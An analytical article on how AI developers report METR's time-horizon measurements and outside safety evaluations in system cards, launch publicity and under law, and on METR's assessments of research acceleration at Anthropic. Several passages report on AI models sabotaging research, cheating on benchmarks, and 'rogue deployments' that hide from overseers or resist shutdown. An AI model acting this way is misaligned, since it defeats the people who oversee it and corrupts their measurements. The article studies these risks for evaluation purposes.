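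To see how close Gemini 3 Pro was, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, the machine-learning research problems that METR counts as eight-hour tasks in its own suite. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. Google left out two of the seven problems because they need internet access, and ran the other five in a scaffold from METR with minimal changes.
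2. The model made 24 attempts at each problem, with a limit of two hours per attempt.
3. A program repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 attempts at random and kept the best score, to simulate a total budget of 32 hours.
4. In one problem the model can't see its score and so can't choose its best attempt. There, Google used the average instead.

Keeping the best of 16 attempts can produce much higher scores than METR's method, which counts every attempt. If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, it has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) of solving it at least once in 16. Using the best attempt is sensible for a safety test, because a company could run a model many times and keep the best result. But the scores can't be converted into a time horizon, because METR needs tasks of many different lengths to fit its curve and counts all of these problems as the same length.

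Google argues that because RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. By February 2026, the scores were no longer low. On a scale where a human expert's reference solution scores 1, Google DeepMind reports an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode. On one problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google counts that result as twice the human score. If the set still had five problems, the average for the other four was about 1.09.

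Google placed both models below the alert threshold, but the Gemini 3.1 Pro card does not state what score would reach it. The threshold must be above 1.27, so a model can beat the expert's solution on average without setting off the early warning. That may be reasonable, since RE-Bench problems are short and well defined compared with a research project, but readers can't judge it without the number. They can at least compare a model's METR time horizon with the 40 hours at which METR said it would start to worry.

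The acceleration threshold depends on what has happened after Google used a model, so a test before launch cannot directly show that a model has reached it. Gemini 3 Pro was below the warning level for automation, and Google infers from this that it had not reached the acceleration threshold. But a model could speed up research a lot without replacing a whole team, an objection METR also made to Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Opus 4.6.

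Google uses what it calls a safety buffer to account for future models. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the real threshold. METR made the same kind of assumption about GPT-5, then turned it into a forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a growth rate and a date. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card includes neither a growth rate nor the time between tests.

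Outside groups did test Gemini 3 Pro. One evaluation examined whether it could sabotage AI research, and the testers concluded that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe that way on its own during internal use. METR had asked an overlapping question about GPT-5. Google DeepMind refers to the testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", although it names Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a separate laboratory trial with an earlier Gemini model. A critic on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog (thezvi) found the anonymity disappointing, arguing that known testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of the release, even if their full reports took longer.

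Google also published less detail in February. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Mowshowitz complains that the model's card only briefly summarizes the safety tests. For the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google had put off the detailed technical report until the models became generally available (*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, 2025), so people were using the preview before they could read the report.

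### Gaps in METR's own list

METR's update log for March 2025 to May 2026 includes one model from xAI, Grok 4, and none from Meta or Amazon, so Meta and Amazon had no newly published METR time horizons for their own models to quote in launch documents. METR also names Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as recent models it had not measured.

METR prioritizes risk assessments, but it sometimes measures a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. Whether a model is on the list therefore doesn't indicate how dangerous METR thought it was.

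METR usually needs at least one to two weeks per evaluation, which explains only part of the delays. For a model that is not yet public, METR first has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behavior in the developer's software interface. For an open model, it has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data, because some of METR's tasks are private. Evaluation and preparation together could account for the 15-day delay for GPT-5.3-Codex, but not the 77-day delay for Gemini 3 Pro.

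METR added estimates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on consecutive days in early February, soon after introducing its larger task suite. It probably waited so that it could test both models on that suite. Waiting would have made the results more useful for comparing models, but they came too late to help anyone check the launch decisions.

### What a missing figure can show

A missing figure is weak evidence about a developer's motives because it has several innocent explanations. METR may not have had time, its test may have been unfinished, or an earlier assessment may have covered the model. A missing figure also doesn't prove that METR did no testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview confirms that METR tested the model but doesn't give the result, and Google doesn't name its testers, who could include METR.

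OpenAI also had little reason to hide the figures that METR later published. The 50% horizons of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 were all under seven hours, far below METR's 40-hour warning level, so publishing them could have reassured regulators. They would also have been good publicity with customers. GPT-5.2's horizon, for example, was more than an hour longer than METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite. The simplest explanation for the missing GPT-5.2 figure is that METR had not finished the estimate when the model launched.

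If a developer were reporting selectively, it would instead have METR's results before each launch, publish the favorable ones and leave out the rest. Mythos Preview and Sol are the only launches discussed so far in which a developer reported METR's test but not its estimate, and METR itself considered both measurements unreliable. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern of selective reporting.

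OpenAI released five models in a row without a METR section in the system card, and could still complete its Preparedness Framework assessment each time. It therefore did not need an outside time-horizon estimate before a launch, though it could add one to its evidence.

### What the law requires

No law or code in force in 2026 specifically requires a METR estimate in a system card. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, comes fairly close. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a large developer that releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may do this in a system card. But it does not have to commission an outside test, and if it does, it does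 not have to publish the evaluators' individual findings.

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions, such as models similar to one already shown to be safe. They report the results to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A sample company framework from METR (2025), which links to the Code, lists independent external assessors under post-release monitoring. METR measured most of the models in this section after their release. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

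## Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 and METR's turn to company-wide assessment

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and included a METR evaluation in the system card. The AI research section of the Opus 5 card, published two months earlier, did not mention METR. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, compared with the 228 tasks in its time-horizon suite. Five were too few to estimate a time horizon, because fitting the curve requires results at many different task lengths.

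METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. A time horizon could help answer the first question but can't answer the second, which is about what happened inside the company.

One of the five tasks was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested how well the model reasons about questions without a checkable answer, using a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR had access to the model for 10 business days.

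### What replaced the task suite

METR's trouble with its suite was already clear in June, when METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

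METR gave no time horizon for Mythos 5. It judged that the model probably could not "fully and reliably automate" research on frontier projects lasting several weeks, and thought the results were consistent with roughly on-trend improvement. Anthropic provided the small amount of extra evidence METR had for this. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

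It got more information for the next models:

| Model | Date of METR's summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 38 hard software tasks, an open-ended research task, a little information from Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Mainly 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and a staff interview, all from Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Includes five tasks over 10 business days |
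| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Mainly one research task, a questionnaire and a staff interview |

For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) describes its own tests as a complement to its primary sources, which were information from Anthropic and what METR already knew about trends and earlier models. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, which METR could not have run itself in 10 business days, and answers from people who use the model daily and know things that no benchmark measures. But because Anthropic produced both the scores and the answers, METR's independence was mostly in its interpretation. METR had similarly relied on OpenAI's scores in June after cheating spoiled its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, but with Mythos 5.1 it planned to rely on the developer's scores from the start.

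### "Consistent with this determination"

In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic puts the model's AI research abilities at or slightly above Mythos 5.1's. It concludes that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Anthropic adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination".

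That claim is weak and easy to mistake for a stronger one. METR says in the same card that it did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds. A few tasks run over two weeks can show that a model makes bad research decisions, but they can hardly distinguish a company moving 1.7 times as fast as before from one moving 2.2 times as fast, and Anthropic's threshold lies between the two.

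METR had more control over the wording than it had with OpenAI's card for Sol, in which OpenAI wrote its own summary. METR drafted the text for the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. Readers can't see any changes Anthropic made.

Anthropic also mentioned METR to customers in its launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The post describes the model as Anthropic's first release since the company called for pacing the frontier, and names METR among the external evaluators that tested it. In that passage, Anthropic reports that METR tested the model but not what it found, so the mention serves as a sign of care. OpenAI's launch posts for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Sol had not mentioned METR.

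In the post, Anthropic says that one customer used Opus 5.5 to move 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, and that the work would have taken an engineering team weeks. Unlike OpenAI's claim that Codex-Max ran for 24 hours, this compares the model's work with human time. But it is a single success that Anthropic chose to report, with no count of failures.

### Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6

The next METR passage, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, was already out of date when METR (2026) published it on 9 November, because its observations date from 23 September. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those whose results a program can check. It based this judgement mainly on the model's performance in Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on what Anthropic told it. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought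 this unlikely. For a broader view, it refers readers to a separate assessment of Anthropic, which it had finished in the meantime using far more internal information.

As of November 2026, METR's list of model reports had no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't mean that METR didn't test them before release, because the list also omits Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and METR published a summary for each of those.

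METR did estimate a horizon for GPT-6 Astra, in its November update on public models. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is about a work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is secondhand and rounded. If it is right, GPT-6 Astra has reached the 40-hour horizon at which METR said, in its GPT-5 report, that it would start to worry.

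METR had set that level 15 months earlier, when it had no model of that ability to study. By late 2026 it could study such models, and it found that they could do long tasks with checkable results but still made poor research decisions. A 40-hour horizon is therefore weaker evidence of danger than METR had assumed, at least for the full automation of research. That conclusion does not extend to a partial acceleration of research, and METR found signs of one at Anthropic.

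### Assessing a company instead of a launch

METR had already tried another kind of assessment in the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk from misaligned AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR nonpublic information and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. Google's cards had never named METR as a tester, and METR's public list had no Meta models, so the assessment included two companies whose launches METR had mostly not covered.

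METR studied the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. In its progress report for March to June, METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

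To judge what the agents could do, METR combined several kinds of evidence:

- information from the companies about how they used agents internally
- six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and research on how benchmark results carry over to real work
- eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight
- public information about how AI performs in practice, including things one would expect to have heard about if agents were more capable

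One of the benchmarks was MirrorCode, which METR built with Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some projects of this kind that would take people weeks. They did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. This mattered for the conclusion because an agent would need all three to escape human control.

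The time horizon had a smaller role. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary, gives it as more than two days and notes that the task suite was saturated. If these are eight-hour working days, the figure only restates METR's 16-hour measurement limit. In the GPT-5 report, METR had argued that the measured horizon was far too short for any of the dangers it assessed. A figure of "more than two days" can't support that argument because it has no upper bound. According to the same summary, 16% of the successes on hard tasks involved cheating, so some of the apparent ability on long tasks was not real.

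METR calls periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessment of a single model at its public release. Its main reason, already given in the GPT-5 card, is that a test just before launch comes too late for dangers that begin with internal use. The timing of the spring exercise supports this. Its window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into wide internal use on 24 February, six weeks before announcing it. METR also found that it could state limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

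METR makes this comparison in a report addressed partly to its donors, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. Periodic assessments can also be slow. METR published this one on 19 May, two months after the window closed, and a company that trains a much stronger model in the meantime may be using it before anyone outside has assessed it. The best arrangement would probably combine a regular assessment of the company with a quick check of whether each new model still fits the assessment's assumptions.

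METR has since proposed using the approach to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI. It wants developers to work with it to produce and share evidence on alignment (including whether training might be hiding signs of worse misbehavior), on whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and on how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. A time horizon alone is not enough to assess any of these, though it may help with the last.

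### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses the question that METR's launch evaluation of Opus 5.5 raised but could not settle. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

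METR had the unreleased models' benchmark scores and the dates on which most Anthropic employees got access to them. The dates let METR place these models on the same timeline as the public ones. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test the unreleased models itself or ask to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The quantitative part of the evidence came from the AECI, Anthropic's index of many benchmarks, and METR compared its growth before and after October 2025:

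| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the main analysis is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do. An unusually slow period before late 2025 would also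 make the recent pace look faster. However, the scores of newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

METR then estimated how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

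These figures put Anthropic very close to its threshold, which covers only acceleration caused by AI. If the overall pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. (Applying the 80% to the logarithm of the pace, which is appropriate if the effects multiply, gives 1.7.) The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 to 2.6 at the high end. Anthropic's statement in the Opus 5.5 card is therefore only narrowly compatible with METR's central estimate, and METR's range extends well past the threshold.

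METR was more critical of Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covered models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but METR thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's comparison of the report's two versions, Anthropic wrote in the public one that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It called an overall speedup above two "plausible", though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

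In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a far larger speed-up than the company's as a whole. Taken literally, that exceeds the tenfold speed-up of researchers that METR treated as a danger level in its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, and its 2025 trial of AI tools had already given it reason to distrust such impressions.

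The two figures may still be consistent. Anthropic said in April that doubling the pace of progress would take about a 40-fold gain in productivity. Under a simple power law, a 12-fold gain would speed up progress by about 60%, not far from the 70 or 80% that METR's figures imply. Ideas that are quicker to try still have to wait for training runs, and most ideas fail. METR also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

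Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact nonpublic information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered. In the spring, by contrast, METR had found no redacted information important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. He may well be right, since anyone doing AI research could use a description of what speeds it up. If so, companies have the most reason to withhold the evidence the public most needs on this question.

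The access was also voluntary. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR notes that it could lose access because it is willing to criticize redactions. It also discloses that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

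Some news coverage omitted the main qualification, which is that METR's estimate concerns benchmark scores on well-specified tasks and that METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

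### Why research ability is getting harder to measure

Longer tasks are more expensive to add because METR measures their length by paying people to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily more than a million dollars, before counting the cost of writing the tasks. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a model with a 16-hour horizon would have a successor at 32 hours in less than four months. The new suite could therefore be nearly saturated by the time it is ready.

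The other problem, which money would not solve, is that a program can score only some kinds of work. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the results there. By contrast, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. A suite of checkable tasks therefore measures the work at which models are improving fastest, and would overstate how close they are to doing all of a researcher's job.

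Models have made some progress on the judgment tasks in METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These ratings depend on who gives them and have no natural unit for calculating a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

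Companies see the same gap. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two that lead its capabilities index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Both results suggest that a high benchmark score or a long time horizon is weaker evidence of ability at ordinary work than it seems.

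METR is also trying to measure directly how much models help researchers. In a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a fine-tuning script run faster, with eight hours of active human time. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Unlike a time horizon, this measures the newer model's effect on people's work. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. It also covers a single task whose result a program can time.

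## Risk evidence or marketing: the cards compared with the launch publicity

METR's time horizons reached the public through news stories, research posts and investor commentary as well as system cards, so a company could use the same number to reassure a regulator and impress a customer. Where and how the company reports the number helps distinguish these uses. If the horizon is meant as risk evidence, the company would place it next to the decision it supports, give the confidence interval, compare the horizon with a dangerous level, and say how long a horizon would have changed the decision. A company using it as advertising would put it near the front, omit the interval, compare it with a rival's, and repeat it in the launch post.

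The table uses these marks for the main launches whose cards report a METR test. A dash means the launch post is not part of the comparison.

| Model | Place in the card | Uncertainty | Compared with | Decision that depends on it | Launch post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Chart caption | No interval | GPT-4o and o1 | None | – |
| o3 and o4-mini | Passage on autonomous capabilities | Rounded figures, with a warning about comparability | Other public models, METR's earlier trend | None | – |
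| GPT-5 | End of the self-improvement section | 95% interval | o3, three kinds of danger | None | No METR figure |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | End of the self-improvement section | 95% interval | A 20-hour ceiling for the next six months | None | No METR figure; "more than 24 hours" of running |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Section on outside tests | No figure | Nothing | None named; part of an "overall risk assessment" | – |
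| GPT-5.6 Sol | One paragraph of its own | No figure; result not robust | Nothing | None | No METR figure |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Executive summary | No figure there | Anthropic's own verdict | None; mentioned in support | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Executive summary and METR's own text | No horizon | Anthropic's own verdict | None; mentioned in support | Names METR, gives no result |

No company named a decision that a longer horizon would have reversed, and none of the launch posts in the last column gives a METR horizon.

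The cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max come closest to using the horizon as risk evidence. In both, OpenAI printed the interval and included METR's reasoning about specific dangers. It didn't rank its models against Claude or Gemini, the obvious comparison for an advertisement. But OpenAI left the 80% horizon of about 30 minutes out of the Codex-Max card, which points toward marketing. That figure would have strengthened the case for low risk but looked poor beside a launch post about 24-hour runs. OpenAI may simply have wanted a short summary.

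As the numbers disappeared from the cards, METR's name became more prominent. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic wrote in the executive summary of its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that testing by "AI safety researchers at METR" had produced findings consistent with its own assessment of low risk. Three weeks later, it used almost the same sentence for Opus 5.5 and also named METR in that model's launch post. Customers can understand this sentence more easily than a confidence interval, but it is harder to check than a number. Anthropic was using METR's involvement as a credential, which is closer to publicity than anything OpenAI did with the time horizons.

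The marks show how a company used a figure, but they are weaker evidence of why it did so. OpenAI put METR's results last in the self-improvement section for two launches in a row, so the placement may just follow a template. For many Claude models, METR published its estimate weeks after the launch post.

### METR's horizons in Anthropic's other publications

Anthropic gave the time horizon more prominence in a June 2026 paper on AI that helps to build AI. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic wrote that the length of tasks models can reliably complete had been doubling every seven months and was now doubling about every four. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, could reliably complete tasks that take people four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do so for tasks that take 12 hours. If the trend held, models might within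 the year be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person days.

The 12-hour figure matches METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, but that estimate is a 50% horizon, and a model that fails half of its 12-hour tasks does not complete them "reliably". OpenAI had also used that word in the GPT-4.5 card, though only in a caption. SmarterX, which writes about AI for business readers, also uses "reliably" in its account of the Anthropic paper, so the word probably comes from Anthropic and not from a careless summary.

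Anthropic meant the paper at least partly as a warning, and The Executive Brief's headline describes the company as calling for slower AI development while preparing to sell shares. Business readers could take the same figures as good news. SmarterX lists the four-month doubling time among its key numbers, alongside Anthropic's $965 billion valuation and reported $47 billion in annualized revenue. The blog Rentier Digital concludes that "the warning and the product catalog are the same document", because an investor would see proof of a lead over competitors where a regulator would see a risk.

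Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic hopes to turn Claude into millions of independent agents that can take on work lasting several weeks. In June, METR had judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects of that length.

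In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", or AI that improves AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. So Anthropic offers investors a share in the ability that METR assesses as a danger. The overlap does not make the risk assessments insincere, but almost any evidence of progress toward automated research will interest buyers of the stock. But according to Franzen, Anthropic also warns in the filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with its agents. In 2025, METR had cited the time human review takes as a reason a tenfold research speed-up was unlikely.

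### Thirty hours of running

Companies have been quicker to advertise how long a model runs than its METR time horizon. Anthropic promoted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 by claiming it could work on software continuously for 30 hours. METR's 50% horizon for the model was 1 hour 53 minutes, about a sixteenth as long. The 24 hours OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about nine times that model's horizon.

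As with Codex-Max, the claim and the horizon can both be true, because Anthropic measured how long the model ran, while METR measured how long the tasks take people. A running time is informative only if the company also says what the model finished, how long that work would have taken a person, and how many such runs failed.

Readers confused METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a person, with how long a model can keep working. Some forum readers took METR's estimate of under two hours as a sign that the 30-hour claim was empty publicity. The estimate can't show that, but they had good reason to ask what 30 hours of work meant for a model that failed half of its two-hour tasks. After METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an online commenter was amazed that software could work for more than four hours, and another reader explained that the four hours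 were how long the tasks would take a person.

Headlines made it easy to mistake human working time for the model's running time. The title of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* leaves unclear which is meant. The article itself is careful, and includes both the much shorter 80% horizon and METR's doubts about the upper limit. Rentier Digital made the mistake outright, citing METR for its claim that Claude Mythos Preview "ran 16 hours straight". METR's 16 hours were human working time, and also the most that its task suite could measure reliably.

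### Five hours beside 42 minutes

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published on 18 February 2026, analyzes millions of interactions to study how people use the company's agents. Part of the study measures the length of turns in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. One session can contain many turns.

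Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but Anthropic focused on the longest ones. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic compared a 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5.

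Anthropic warned that METR's estimate is not directly comparable with the figure from Claude's use in practice. METR tests a model without human interaction or real consequences, whereas in practice Claude stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it. Anthropic also distinguished the time a person would need for a task from the time the model runs. Even so, it concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, and called the gap a "deployment overhang".

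The comparison with METR is weak support for that conclusion. METR has found that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. An agent seven times as fast would finish five hours of human work in about 42 minutes, so the longest turns would show no gap. Users also have good reason to delegate less than the 50% horizon suggests, since someone who wants Opus 4.5 to succeed four times out of five would need to limit it to tasks of less than half an hour.

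Anthropic's own data is better evidence. Claude Code turns grew longer at a steady rate, with no jump when a new model came out, so users' trust and habits probably limited turn length at least as much as the model's ability did. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

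Anthropic has a commercial interest in finding that customers could delegate more, but it mainly used the finding to argue for better monitoring of agents after release. It also reported results that make the finding less useful as marketing. Experienced users let Claude act without approval more often than beginners did, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic treats the horizon more carefully here than in any of its other publications that cite it. The newsletter Latent Space kept the caveat when it reported the findings, describing Anthropic's data and the METR chart as somewhat different stories that point in a similar direction.

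### The graph as proof of progress

A company can benefit from a long horizon without publishing it, because METR puts each estimate on a public chart and journalists, investors and researchers spread it. The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5 calls its horizon the highest score ever recorded, a claim that would have suited Anthropic's launch post, but the estimate did not exist yet. When METR added Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the whole tech world seemed to hang on updates to one graph and that the mood had gone from feverish to panicked. It also claimed that AI gets twice as good every seven months, although METR measures only the length of certain tasks.

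People also use the chart in serious work on risk, so the same trend can be cited both to warn about advanced AI and to argue for investing in it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI capabilities and risks. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from version 1.1 of the measure that horizons are growing about tenfold a year. It considers this suggestive evidence that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, is roughly three years away, though it expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027.

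If METR reports that a model has the longest time horizon so far but is still far from dangerous, the finding can serve as publicity, because it gives the developer both a claim to leadership and a safety endorsement. This can happen without METR intending it or the developer doing anything.

The system cards look less like marketing. In the GPT-5 card, the horizon appears deep in the self-improvement section, and the top of its interval is about four times the bottom. Few customers will read that far, and those who do will learn that the figure is uncertain. OpenAI also did not use the 270-hour figure for Sol, which a company that saw the horizon mainly as advertising would have mentioned, with or without the caveats.

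METR also presents its GPT-5 work as an assessment of the risk of losing control of AI, not as a contest between models. It still benefits from the attention, because a nonprofit that depends on donations and voluntary access needs to be known. Lee (2026) calls the chart METR's calling card in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

### The critics and METR's answers

Lee thinks the chart, especially the Opus 4.6 estimate, has done a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress. That estimate was about twice the one for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the acceleration may be a statistical artifact. Qualifications are easily lost, even in Lee's own list of horizons, which describes what each model "could" do without giving the 50% success rate.

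METR's staff acknowledged that the estimate was imprecise. David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the first estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. METR does not seem to have oversold that number, but people who see only the chart will miss these warnings.

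Nathan Witkin objects to much more than the noise. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure has too many compounding flaws to support any meaningful conclusion, and that people accept it because it looks rigorous and fits a story they already believe. The main objections are:

- The tasks are unrealistic. On the messier half of the original suite, no model that METR had tested succeeded more than 30% of the time.
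- Models may have seen some answers in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the suite and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks.
- The human times come from a small group recruited mainly through METR employees' professional network, with about three successful attempts per task.
- METR paid these people by the hour, and only the fastest person on a task earned the bonus for speed, so most had a reason to work slowly.
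- The confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times.

The last objection is correct, and it matters because it means the published intervals are too narrow. The argument about pay is plausible, but Witkin has no measurement of how much the pay slowed people down. The contractors were slow compared with experts, as METR's own finding about its code repository shows.

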